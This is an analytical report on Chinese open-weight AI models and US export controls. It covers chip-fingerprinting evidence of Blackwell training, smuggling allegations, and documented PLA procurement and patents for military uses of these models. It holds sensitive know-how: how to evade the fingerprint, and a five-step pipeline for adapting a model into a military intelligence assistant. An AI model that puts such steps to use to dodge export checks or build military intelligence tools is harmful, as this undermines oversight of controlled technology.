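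In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness against security. Because the government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, he infers that officials did not consider the releases an unacceptable risk. Their decision is evidence of how they see the risks to China, but they may care less about risks to an American power grid.

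### Disagreements of fact and disagreements of value

Evidence could in principle settle most of what divides these critics from people such as Remler and Fedasiuk.

| Question | The case for a distinct danger | The replies |
|---|---|---|
| How much do Chinese models owe to American chips and models? | Enough that withholding both would slow China | Amodei agrees. Chan thinks distillation cannot explain the laboratories' strength, and Beijing denies theft |
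| Do open weights help the PLA? | The PLA draws on commercial laboratories, by contract or by download | Amodei: publication is irrelevant, and a secret model could be worse |
| Are the models good enough to be dangerous? | Yes, even if they trail the best American ones | Albergotti: not yet, in July 2026 |
| Do open weights help attackers more than defenders? | Yes, because nobody can monitor or recall them | The July letter favours defenders. Amodei thinks the opposite at least as likely |
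| Can a developer harm people who run its model on their own servers? | Yes, through hidden flaws | Samm Sacks: what matters is who runs the server |
| Do cheap models weaken American AI? | Yes, by cutting the revenue that pays for research | The July letter: competition spurs innovation and spreads the gains |
| Would restricting the models' use reduce the danger? | Supporters want at least to keep them out of sensitive systems | Amodei and Albergotti: a ban would not stop the people who misuse them |

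Even complete answers to these questions would leave other disagreements, such as how to weigh the misuse of AI against its concentration in a few companies. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher whose blog post is translated in ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap for everyone because he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share it. Someone who fears an engineered virus more than a monopoly could accept all of Liu's facts and still want the most capable models kept closed.

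People also differ on how much proof to demand before acting. The July letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants models tested before release. Waiting for proof means accepting some irreversible harm, but acting early sometimes holds back a model that would have hurt no one.

How much the danger matters also depends on whose interests count. For Remler and Amodei, keeping the United States ahead of China is a goal in itself or nearly one, and the July letter also appeals to American leadership. A health ministry in Indonesia might reasonably care more about having a model that neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off. Even among Americans who want a lead, Qian's question about how large it should be has no purely technical answer, because the answer depends on how much risk from China they would accept in return for more time to make their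 own models safe.

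## Which chips the models were trained on, and whether it matters

Until November 2026, claims that Chinese laboratories were training models on Blackwell chips relied on anonymous sources or on officials who published no evidence. Then Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, reported finding traces of the chips in the models' weights. His study makes it very likely that four Chinese developers had access to Blackwell hardware. It doesn't show whether any of them smuggled chips, or how much weaker their models would have been without Blackwell.

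### The accusations

In December 2025 DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwell chips, according to The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model*. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarises the allegation that smugglers had the chips installed in data centres in countries that could legally buy them, waited until the server companies had inspected the sites, then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. The story relied on six unnamed sources, and Nvidia called such reports far-fetched, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*.

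The method is at least plausible, because US prosecutors have alleged something similar in a separate case, though the charges are unproven. They charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers to China from $2.5 billion worth bought in 2024 and 2025. PC Gamer's *The co-founder of a major datacenter company has been charged with smuggling* reports the allegation that workers used a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and put them on dummy servers to fool inspectors.

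The next accusation came on 23 February 2026, when a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, which were probably in its data centre in Inner Mongolia (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). According to The Decoder, the official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of the chips before releasing the model, but would not say how the company had obtained the chips.

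On 22 July, Kratsios, the White House science adviser, claimed that Moonshot had obtained servers fitted with GB300 chips and had also used GB300s in Thailand, probably for training (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Exporting the servers to a Chinese company without a licence would break US law, but renting chips in Thailand appeared to be legal at the time.

None of these statements came with evidence that an outsider could check. The three accusations may also not be independent, since the officials and the journalists' sources could have been relying on the same information.

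### How starting values can identify a chip

DePue's method depends on initialisation, the step before training in which software fills a model's weights with random-looking numbers. The software calculates these numbers from a chosen starting number, the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. PyTorch, the most common software for the job, generates the numbers with an algorithm called Philox.

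A large model needs billions of starting values, so a graphics processor generates them in many threads that run in parallel. Each thread produces its own sequence of values, and the threads fill the list of weights in turn, so changing the number of threads changes where the values end up.

Suppose a tiny model has twelve weights, and the seed gives four possible workers these sequences:

- Worker A: 7, 2, 9, 5
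- Worker B: 4, 1, 8, 3
- Worker C: 6, 0, 2, 7
- Worker D: 5, 3, 1, 4

A chip with three workers uses only A, B and C. A chip with four uses them all.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three workers | 7 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Four workers | 7 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 1 |

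If training changes every weight except those in positions 5, 6 and 7, and the published file has 2, 1 and 0 there, the file is consistent with the chip with four workers. The chip with three workers would have put 1, 0 and 9 there.

On a real chip, the number of workers depends on the number of processing units, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. Hopper chips have 132, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. For large sets of weights, each unit runs 2,048 threads. Following the toy example, the first worker's second number would be in position 270,337 on a Hopper chip, 303,105 on a B200 and 311,297 on a GB200.

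The method works only if some starting values survive training. A language model has a row of weights for every token in its vocabulary, and developers usually reserve some tokens that never appear in the training text. Training adjusts weights in response to the text, so the rows for these unused tokens can keep their exact starting values. Many other weights still faintly resemble theirs. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed identifying models by the lasting traces of their random starting values, so the idea that these traces persist doesn't depend on DePue's study alone.

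DePue did not know the seeds, so he searched for them. Kasanmascheff reports in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* that DePue tried roughly six trillion combinations of seed and layout, then tested the best ones on weights he had kept out of the search. With so many attempts, some combinations will fit well by luck. DePue calculated that the best match by luck alone would be about 8 standard deviations above random variation. The strongest results for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations.

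### The six models

The models that match Blackwell all came out after March 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3 fit a chip with 148 processing units. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1-Pro, and Ling-3.1-flash from the financial technology company Ant Group fit one with 152. Earlier models from the same four companies match Hopper. Moonshot made K3.1-Pro by training K3 further, so it would have inherited K3's pattern. At most five of the six models were therefore trained from scratch.

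DePue then tested two of the matches on real chips. A B300 exactly reproduced 445 of the 469 rows he selected from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Of the other 24 rows, 16 were very similar and training had partly altered 8, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). An H100, which is a Hopper chip, reproduced none of the rows. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values, while the B300 failed to reproduce them. DeepSeek used the same seed for both models, so the seed cannot explain the difference. For Kimi K3, a rented GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows that DePue tested.

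He also applied the method to 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. "In every case, our method agrees with the public announcement," he writes, as quoted in Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise*. This agreement matters more than the very large statistical scores, which rule out luck but not faulty reasoning. A method that confused one chip with another should have failed on some of the 24.

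The remaining alternative is AMD's MI300X chip, which has 304 processing units. DePue showed that it can produce the same layouts if its operator switches off all but 148 or 152 of them. He ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash by using the fact that AMD and Nvidia chips round some calculations differently. Of the 377 surviving values where the two makers' results differ, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. He could not run this check on the other five models, but nobody has suggested why a company would disable half of every expensive chip it owned. The United States also restricts exports of the MI300X to China, according to The Vanguard USA, so the AMD explanation would not clear the developers of using restricted chips.

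Outside checking is still limited. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports DePue saying that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic independently checked the results, but he did not name them. As of mid-November, the public code came with data for five sets of weights, which did not include DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1-Pro, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. But anyone with a B300 and DeepSeek's published file can attempt the most important test, which makes DePue's claim easier to check than anything officials have said on the subject.

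### From the first step to the whole training run

Initialisation takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training does. A team could generate the starting weights on a few rented Blackwell chips, copy the file to a cluster of Hopper or Huawei chips, and train there for three months. The published model would carry the same fingerprint. DePue acknowledges this in the 12 November revision of his report, writing that the fingerprint "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training". Claburn, in *Chinese AI labs are training models on Nvidia's Blackwell despite export controls*, quotes DePue's bolder headline claim that the four companies "are using that hardware to create their AI models".

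The models were probably trained on the same chips that created their starting weights. Engineers normally create those weights on the cluster that will train the model, and it is unlikely that all four companies did otherwise. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the fingerprints also match earlier allegations by US officials. Those allegations did not include MiniMax or Ant Group, so the evidence about their training is weaker.

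The fingerprint cannot show where a chip is or who owns it, because a B300 produces the same numbers in Inner Mongolia as in Malaysia. DePue says that nobody has reported a US licence for these companies to receive Blackwell chips. That leaves unlicensed purchase and foreign rental as the obvious possibilities, and his study gives no reason to think one more likely than the other.

DeepSeek evidently did not remove the signs from V4-Flash, although the official had predicted in February that it would. DePue found no recognisable pattern in the later DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The company may have erased the pattern, changed how it creates starting weights, or used a different kind of chip.

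Estimates of how many chips the companies used are much less reliable than the fingerprints. DePue calculates them from the size of a model and the amount of text in its training, assuming that the chips that initialised the model also trained it, at 35% of their rated speed. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash this gives 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwell chips running for six to eight weeks, but his full range is 250 to 4,500 chips. The press figure of about 12,000 chips for the five largest runs adds up several such guesses, including 4,500 for Kimi K3 and 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The revised report says its authors are not confident in the counts, which are useful for little more than a rough idea of cluster size.

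Estimates of total smuggling are no firmer. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that about two million advanced chips reached China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes that hid their destination. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* reports that Epoch AI also found trade figures consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling through Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025. Two million chips would cost tens of billions of dollars, so both figures can be right only if a small share of the smuggled chips went through Malaysia.

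### Other ways to build a strong model

Some leading Chinese laboratories seem to manage without Blackwell. The newest models that DePue examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still match Hopper. This doesn't show whether those companies bought their chips legally, because the H100, the H200 and the H800, a version Nvidia made for China, all leave the same fingerprint, and the US government has treated them differently over the years. Companies also combine chip generations. Moonshot built Kimi K2.7-Code on weights from the Hopper era, but a small part of the model matches the Blackwell B200 or B300.

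Many companies rent computing power abroad. Fernholz cites an Epoch AI estimate that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was to get access to 36,000 Blackwell chips there, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report that DePue used for his cost estimates. Sam Bresnick, the Georgetown analyst, told TechCrunch in the summer that it makes no sense to keep chips out of mainland China and then let the same companies do "whatever you want" in Malaysia. His objection is reasonable if the controls are meant to limit what Chinese laboratories can train, but weaker if they are meant to stop the Chinese state from seizing or reselling the hardware, because a data center operator in Malaysia can cut off a customer.

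American controls would become irrelevant if Chinese laboratories could train their models on Chinese chips, but so far few have done so for their largest models. Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on Chinese chips, and Zhipu says it did the same with GLM-Image, an image generator. But Epoch AI studied 1,604 job advertisements from Chinese AI companies and concluded that laboratories often use domestic chips to run finished models and rarely use them for the main training of large ones. Hugging Face audited the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its site as of May, and Zhipu was the only notable laboratory it found that had disclosed using Huawei's Ascend chips. Companies don't have to disclose their hardware, so the audit may well have missed others.

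DeepSeek has experimented with Huawei chips but reportedly struggled with their performance. The Decoder describes Nvidia's Blackwell chips as well suited to DeepSeek's methods because they have hardware that speeds up sparse attention, a technique that saves computation by having the model focus on selected parts of a long text. Some reports suggest that DeepSeek has since moved more of its work to Huawei's Ascend chips, but running a model on them is much easier than training one.

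Distillation can reduce the number of chips a company needs, because another company has already done the computing to train the stronger model. In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models' abilities, according to the Alliance for American Manufacturing. About two weeks later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of unfairly harvesting data from its models to train their own. A US cybersecurity advisory addressed the subject in September, and Beijing rejected it.

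The accusers are in a position to know because they can see the traffic on their own services, but they also compete with the companies they accuse. Records of who sent the questions cannot show how much the answers improved the model. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the answers. Nobody has published such a comparison for Kimi K3 or DeepSeek-V4, so the share of their ability that comes from distillation is unknown. Distillation also does not remove the need for chips, because developers still need them to train a model with trillions of weights on the answers.

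### Whether the chips make the models more dangerous

As with the parcel fraud, a finished model is equally useful to a criminal whichever chips it was trained on. The rows that identify the chip survived because they belong to tokens that never appeared in the training text, and for the same reason they have almost no influence on what the model writes.

The serious version of the argument is that Kimi K3 might not exist yet without Blackwell chips. By the US government's measure, a B200 does about 2.3 times as much computing as an H200. If Moonshot used 4,500 Blackwell chips, it would have needed some 10,000 H200s to finish in the same time. With only 4,500 H200s, a run of two to three months would have taken roughly five to seven months. This estimate ignores differences in memory and networking and relies on DePue's uncertain chip count, but it suggests that Blackwell saved Moonshot months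 rather than years on the final run.

The full saving could be larger. Laboratories run many experiments before the final run, and DePue thinks their total spending on restricted chips is probably in the billions of dollars, far more than the $200 million to $300 million he estimates for a single large cluster. A company that can try ten designs in the time its rival needs for four will usually find a better one. However, Zhipu and Alibaba have kept up reasonably well with models that are consistent with Hopper chips. Hugging Face's staff found Zhipu's GLM-5.2 good enough to analyse a break-in, which suggests that some useful security skills don't depend on the newest chips.

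Losing all American chips would be a much bigger change than having to use Hopper instead of Blackwell, since both are American designs. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours export controls, estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026. Unrestricted sales of the H200 would cut that advantage to 1.2 to 6.7 times. The estimate leaves out chips that China already has, and its assumption of no smuggling looks optimistic. But even a much smaller gap would make it hard for several Chinese companies to train models of K3's size at once. The Institute for Progress also notes that Chinese technology firms repeatedly name the shortage of chips as their greatest bottleneck.

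Controls also do harm by this same measure, because they give Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that the restrictions have spurred China's chip industry, with Huawei's Ascend and other domestic processors spreading quickly since 2024. Chinese firms would have had some reason to develop their own chips anyway, so it is hard to say how much the controls added. If the effect is large, withholding chips gains a delay now but reduces influence later.

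Chips are also needed to run a model after it is trained. Moonshot quickly ran out of computing capacity for Kimi K3 and put new subscribers on a waiting list, according to Tom's Hardware. If K3 had been closed, the shortage would have limited how many people could use it. Once the weights were public, other companies, many of them in countries where Nvidia sells freely, could run the model on their own chips. Hardware controls therefore limit the spread of closed Chinese models more than the spread of open ones.

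Access to American chips probably made the danger arrive sooner. Blackwell chips alone may have brought it a few months earlier, and American chips as a whole considerably more, though nobody has measured either effect. A delay of a few months could help a hospital that is still fixing its software. It could also help the US armed forces if the PLA uses these models, which the PLA's published requests for Nvidia hardware make more plausible. But such a delay makes little difference to a risk that will still exist in ten years.

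### What the November rule can reach

The US rule that took effect in November 2026 makes sense as an attempt to lengthen the delay. It cannot affect the copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded, but it could make the next model like it harder to train.

Its threshold for serving Chinese companies is equivalent to 334 B200 chips in one data centre. DePue's main estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is three to four times that number, and his estimate for Kimi K3 is more than thirteen times. Only the bottom of his range for V4-Flash, 250 chips, is below the threshold. A company could try to spread a run like K3's over fourteen data centres, each just below the limit, but chips training one model together must constantly exchange results, which is slow and technically difficult between distant sites. Staying below the limit would be much easier for a company renting small clusters for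 experiments or for running finished models.

The rule's effect depends on where the chips are, which the fingerprints cannot show. If Moonshot trained K3 on rented GB300s in Thailand, the rule addresses the problem directly, since Thailand is one of the five countries it names. The licences it requires should also make it harder to send new chips to Malaysia or Singapore and then quietly on to China. If DeepSeek's chips are already in Inner Mongolia, a rule about foreign data centres will not remove them. The rule also doesn't cover computing power rented inside the United States. Tom's Hardware points to a recent deal between Tencent and the American cloud company Oracle as a sign that such rentals are possible. They would at least let the US government see who the customers are.

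DePue's method could help officials judge whether the rule is working. If the leading Chinese open-weight models of late 2027 still match chips with 148 or 152 processing units, restricted chips are probably still getting past the controls. But the developers have also read about the method, and could evade it by generating the starting weights on an ordinary Hopper chip or overwriting the unused rows before publication. The model would work just as well.

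## Whether the Chinese military uses them, and what open weights add

Slowing Chinese laboratories down protects the US armed forces only if the PLA uses what those laboratories make. PLA units have advertised for Chinese open-weight models since at least 2024, which shows that they want them. At least one military hospital says it has approved one for use with patients, and a contractor says it has supplied a model to two military universities. Nobody has published evidence of such a model affecting a military operation. Claims about the PLA are often wrong because people assume that it has bought what it wants, or that what it has bought works.

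### Six grades of evidence

Suppose a PLA unit wants a language model to translate intercepted radio messages. Its interest could leave six kinds of evidence behind.

| Evidence | In this example | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | Officers publish a test on 200 recordings | Someone in the PLA has considered the idea and perhaps tried it |
| Patent | Their academy applies to patent the method | The academy thinks the method worth protecting, whether or not it has built anything |
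| Procurement notice | The unit advertises for a translation system | The unit wants one |
| Contract award | The unit names the winning bidder | A company has promised to supply one |
| Confirmed deployment | The unit, or someone with direct knowledge, describes it in use | People are using it, well or badly |
| Effect in operations | A translation reveals a ship the unit would have missed | The model made a military difference |

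Evidence becomes scarcer further down the table. Armies have to advertise for suppliers but keep quiet about what works, so the lack of public evidence of use in operations is only a weak sign that there has been none.

### Papers and patents

Military researchers have made some of the boldest claims about DeepSeek, and *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a Jamestown Foundation study, collects several of them. According to one paper from the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a PLA institution, training DeepSeek used about 40% less energy than training models of GPT-4's class. According to another paper, DeepSeek is an eighth of GPT-4's size, small enough for a drone. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size or energy use, so both comparisons depend on guesses.

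Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported in May 2025 that their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and said human planners would have needed 48 hours. Reuters, which reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records that October, could not verify these figures. They imply about five thousandths of a second per scenario, which is far too little time for a large language model to reason about each one unless it ran on an enormous cluster. Ordinary simulation software presumably did most of the computation.

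*Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, describes five patent applications from PLA institutes that involve generative AI in intelligence work. One would turn English-language websites into Chinese news briefs, and another would process satellite images. Beihang University, known for its military aviation research, has applied to patent a way of using DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to deal with small, slow aircraft. Reuters also counted two dozen tenders and patents for drones that recognise targets or fly together with little human help, but drones can do both without a language model.

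Neither Haver nor Reuters treats a patent as proof of a working system. Haver adds that people who develop or sell these tools have a reason to exaggerate how well they work.

### What military units have asked for

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown's CSET, is the largest public study of PLA purchasing. It draws on more than 9,000 AI-related notices from 2023 and 2024. These cover technologies from virtual reality to self-driving vehicles, not just language models, and they stop just before DeepSeek released R1.

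Most of the notices the researchers reviewed had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. They think many were trial purchases from which the PLA expected little. They say the notices don't show whether the requests produced anything that worked, or whether the PLA adopted it.

Later notices name particular models. McFaul and Bresnick describe several such notices from 2025. A November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China includes more recent ones. The news agency IANS covered the report in *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

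| Date | What the unit wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models for a military office network, adaptable on site | Zhipu's GLM |
| March 2025 | A cyber range, where staff practise on computer systems | DeepSeek "and other large models" |
| May 2025 | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B |
| August 2025 | Translation, document drafting, flight path analysis and image comparison | DeepSeek |
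| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | DeepSeek, Qwen |
| May 2026 | Development of software and AI agents on an internal network | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax |
| July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |

In two other requests, one unit wanted a DeepSeek-based system to command a cluster of unmanned vehicles, and another wanted DeepSeek for propaganda and "psychological attack". McFaul and Bresnick give no dates for these requests.

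The cyber range is the most worrying item in the table because the unit in Anhui Province asked for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The House committees cite a 10 July notice for a military cyber range that uses the same two phrases. It may be the same project advertised again, so it would be rash to count two projects. Cyber ranges are for training, and according to IANS the committees did not identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

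The studies also use different counting methods. Cheung and Lau found dozens of notices asking for DeepSeek-based tools in six months of 2025. Reuters saw a dozen such notices that year, and only one that mentioned Qwen. Haver found more than 150 references to DeepSeek by late May 2025, but some were repeated mentions of the same document. These counts probably overlap a lot, so they should not be added together.

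Dozens of notices are also a tiny share of the total. The PLA's platform publishes around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in six months. But the share is a poor measure of importance, because the PLA also buys things like food and fuel, and its most sensitive purchases never appear on the platform.

Outsiders can check only part of this. The notices that Probasco and colleagues used are no longer online, and the researchers withhold the references because the documents are sensitive. Reuters could not verify all the tenders Cheung and Lau had seen. In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick promised a fuller study of the PLA's language models. It isn't among the September studies at the top of CSET's *Reports* page, so their short article remains the main public account of that research.

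### From contracts to working systems

Haver traced one request as far as the bidding results. In November 2024, an organization, probably a PLA body, requested a system that would use a large model to monitor the internet for early signs of infectious disease. A Beijing company, Zhongke Wenge, came first in the bidding a month later. The documents Haver describes don't name a model, so the award is evidence of interest in generative AI but doesn't show whether the system would use open weights.

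According to Cheung and Lau, private companies have won more of the contracts to build DeepSeek-based tools than state-owned companies have. They say Shanxi 100 Trust won one of the biggest. The company also has defence contracts worth tens of millions of renminbi (several million dollars), but those are for AI hardware, which it builds mainly around Huawei processors. A contract for servers that can run DeepSeek is weaker evidence that the military uses DeepSeek than a contract for a DeepSeek system, because the buyer may run something else on the servers.

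The 2024 annual report of the data company TRS lists NUDT and the PLA National Defense University among the customers for its model for open-source intelligence, the analysis of public material such as news and social media. TRS says it built the underlying system on a DeepSeek model. Haver concludes from this that the PLA is likely using DeepSeek for intelligence.

That seems reasonable, since a company takes a bigger risk by inventing customers in an annual report than in a brochure. But TRS's whole open-source intelligence business earned only 25 million renminbi that year, about $3.4 million.

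In February 2025, the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a self-driving military vehicle that uses DeepSeek. It can carry out support tasks at 50 kilometres an hour, according to Reuters. The P60 is a real product, but the PLA may never buy it.

The clearest reported deployment is at the general hospital of the PLA's Central Theatre Command. The hospital said it had authorised the "embedded deployment" of DeepSeek's R1-70B to suggest treatment plans to doctors, with all data kept on local servers, according to The Independent's *China reportedly using DeepSeek AI model to support its military*. The military general hospital in Beijing has connected DeepSeek to its patient records. Bresnick told the South China Morning Post that settings like these let the PLA experiment before it moves on to riskier uses.

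It may well do so, but military hospitals' use of DeepSeek is poor evidence of such a plan. Civilian hospitals across China were adopting DeepSeek at the same time, and military doctors have the same paperwork. Cheung and Lau report that Chinese police forces, which have also publicized their adoption of DeepSeek, still use it mostly for drafting documents and other basic tasks.

### What US officials allege

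In October 2025, a State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The published remarks included no evidence, and DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about military use of its technology.

Two months later, nine Republican committee chairs offered evidence in a letter that Republic World (2025) reported. They cited PLA notices from April to October 2025 that requested DeepSeek-based tools. Cheung and Lau studied the same six months, so the letter probably repeats their finding and, if so, adds no new evidence.

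None of these notices can establish that DeepSeek helped the military at all, let alone willingly. Anyone can download its models, so a contractor in Shanxi can build a military system on one without DeepSeek knowing. Showing that DeepSeek cooperated would require other evidence, such as a contract between DeepSeek and a military unit, or DeepSeek engineers working on a military network.

The House committees report that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees understand the bureau's work to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the bureau and the company, but don't say what anyone discussed.

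The visits suggest that the visitors wanted more than Zhipu's published weights, which they could have downloaded without visiting. They may have wanted technical support or an early look at unreleased models, or they may have been ordinary customers. The report has a classified annex, so the committees may know more than they published.

### Doubts within the PLA

Many PLA writers are unconvinced. Researchers at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy think R1 is too large for small unmanned vehicles in the field. According to Cheung and Lau, the researchers consider DeepSeek's V3 compact enough, but say it reasons less deeply and sometimes gives dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Military authors can be wrong about the models they assess. DeepSeek published both R1 and V3 at 671 billion parameters, so this comparison must involve another version or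 a mistake.

Defence institutes have complained about unpredictable response times, results they could not reproduce when the network was under strain, and tests with too few examples to be informative. In 2024 researchers from the PLA's Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities wrote that language models produce too many fabrications to be used directly for open-source intelligence. Others at the academy warned that the models' limits could have "catastrophic consequences" in command systems, Haver reports.

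Haver also points out that Chinese models have to conform to Communist Party ideology, so an analyst who relies on one may get a less objective picture of a foreign government. A Chinese model could therefore be a worse tool for the PLA than an equally capable foreign one.

The PLA also has reason to press ahead because it hopes AI decision aids will make up for weaknesses in its officers, according to Probasco and colleagues. But if the officers' judgement is as weak as their superiors fear, they are less likely to notice when the software is wrong.

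### The PLA's American chips

Chinese military buyers have also sought US-designed AI chips. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for them between 2023 and 2026, some for restricted chips. Besides the sixteen H100s, they cite a July 2025 request for a server with Nvidia H20s to run simulations. A year earlier, a PLA unit wanted to rent 10 million core hours on a supercomputer and required the supplier to be able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips.

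Patent applications indicate that military researchers are using some of this hardware. Reuters found 35 applications that mentioned A100s and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips, all from NUDT or seven universities known for defence research. In June 2025 the PLA Rocket Force University of Engineering applied to patent a system for detecting targets in remote-sensing images, and said it had trained the system on A100s. Reuters could not tell whether the A100s had reached China before the United States restricted their export in 2022.

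Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. A company spokesman told Reuters that small quantities of old, second-hand products don't enable anything new, and that China has more than enough domestic chips for its armed forces. Some evidence supports Nvidia's position. Many notices require domestic technology, and Cheung told Reuters that the PLA was increasingly using contractors that claim to use only Chinese hardware. But a laboratory that asks for H100s by name evidently prefers them, regardless of official policy.

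Such purchases are large enough to run and fine-tune some models, but not to train a leading one, which takes thousands of chips. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at its usual precision, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two chips can run it and sixteen leave ample room for fine-tuning. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes in total, too little even to hold Kimi K3, whose 2.8 trillion parameters would take up about 1,400 gigabytes if each were stored in four bits.

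A PLA unit that can get a model's weights for free is limited mainly by hardware, and larger models need more of it. Export controls can make that hardware harder to get, even when they come too late to affect the model's training. They cannot stop the unit from using Huawei chips or a smaller model, and smaller models keep improving.

### The PLA's American models

Before DeepSeek became popular, PLA researchers built on foreign models. In June 2024, a team that included Academy of Military Science researchers published a study in which they adapted Meta's small Llama 13B model for military open-source intelligence. In an October 2024 patent application, the National University of Defense Technology described using two other Llama models to process satellite data.

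The academy has also considered using a closed model. In June 2024 its War Research Institute applied to patent a way of turning news about political and economic events into datasets. The application discussed fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's interface, which would mean sending the training examples to OpenAI's servers. The academy could accept this for public news but would be unlikely to accept it for intercepted messages.

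In September 2024, the academy's Systems Engineering Institute filed a patent application with "distillation" in its title. The institute wanted to pair large models with lightweight ones to summarise open-source intelligence cheaply, and named ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude among the models it could use. The application doesn't prove that the institute ever collected answers from these models, but it suggests that the PLA has considered copying American models itself, besides benefiting from any copying by Chinese companies.

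A less obvious American contribution to the "DeepSeek" models that PLA buyers like is Meta's Llama. DeepSeek made the only 70-billion-parameter model in its January 2025 release by fine-tuning Llama on R1's answers. The R1-70B in the Central Theatre Command's hospital, the clearest reported case of the PLA deploying a Chinese open-weight model, is almost certainly that model. So is the DeepSeek-70B that the laboratory wanted to run on its H100s.

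### What the weights make easier

The PLA could get closed Chinese models by contract or by law, but published weights make some things easier.

The most obvious advantage of open weights is that a military can run the model offline. Armies keep sensitive work on networks with no connection to the internet, and a unit can bring in a downloaded model on a disk. Closed models can also be installed on a customer's premises, but the developer has to agree and often has to provide staff.

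Secrecy gives the PLA another reason to want the weights. The Ordnance Science and Research Academy, part of Norinco, patented a method for turning ChatGLM, an open-weight model from Zhipu and Tsinghua University, into a military intelligence assistant. As Haver describes it, the academy would:

1. Gather material from public sources, informants, intercepted signals, maps and satellite images, and technical data on weapons.
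2. Turn it into nine datasets, covering subjects such as intelligence reports and tactics.
3. Build training examples from these datasets and have military specialists check them.
4. Fine-tune the model on the examples with a technique that adjusts only a small share of its weights, which keeps the cost down.
5. Connect the result to a database of current intelligence, so that it doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training.

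Published weights let the academy do all the work on its own premises, without having to give secret material to a commercial developer or persuade the developer to hand over the weights of a closed model. If the PLA ever builds a good intelligence model, it will probably do so in roughly this way, with the help of published weights.

Open weights also allow a company with no ties to any AI laboratory to compete for military work. DataExa, a defence software company in Xiamen, says it developed its "Tianji" military model with a platform that includes ChatGLM, Llama and BLOOM, a model from the international research project BigScience. DataExa did not need permission from the developers of these models. Many PLA projects have small budgets and last only a few months, so negotiating a licence could easily use up the available money and time.

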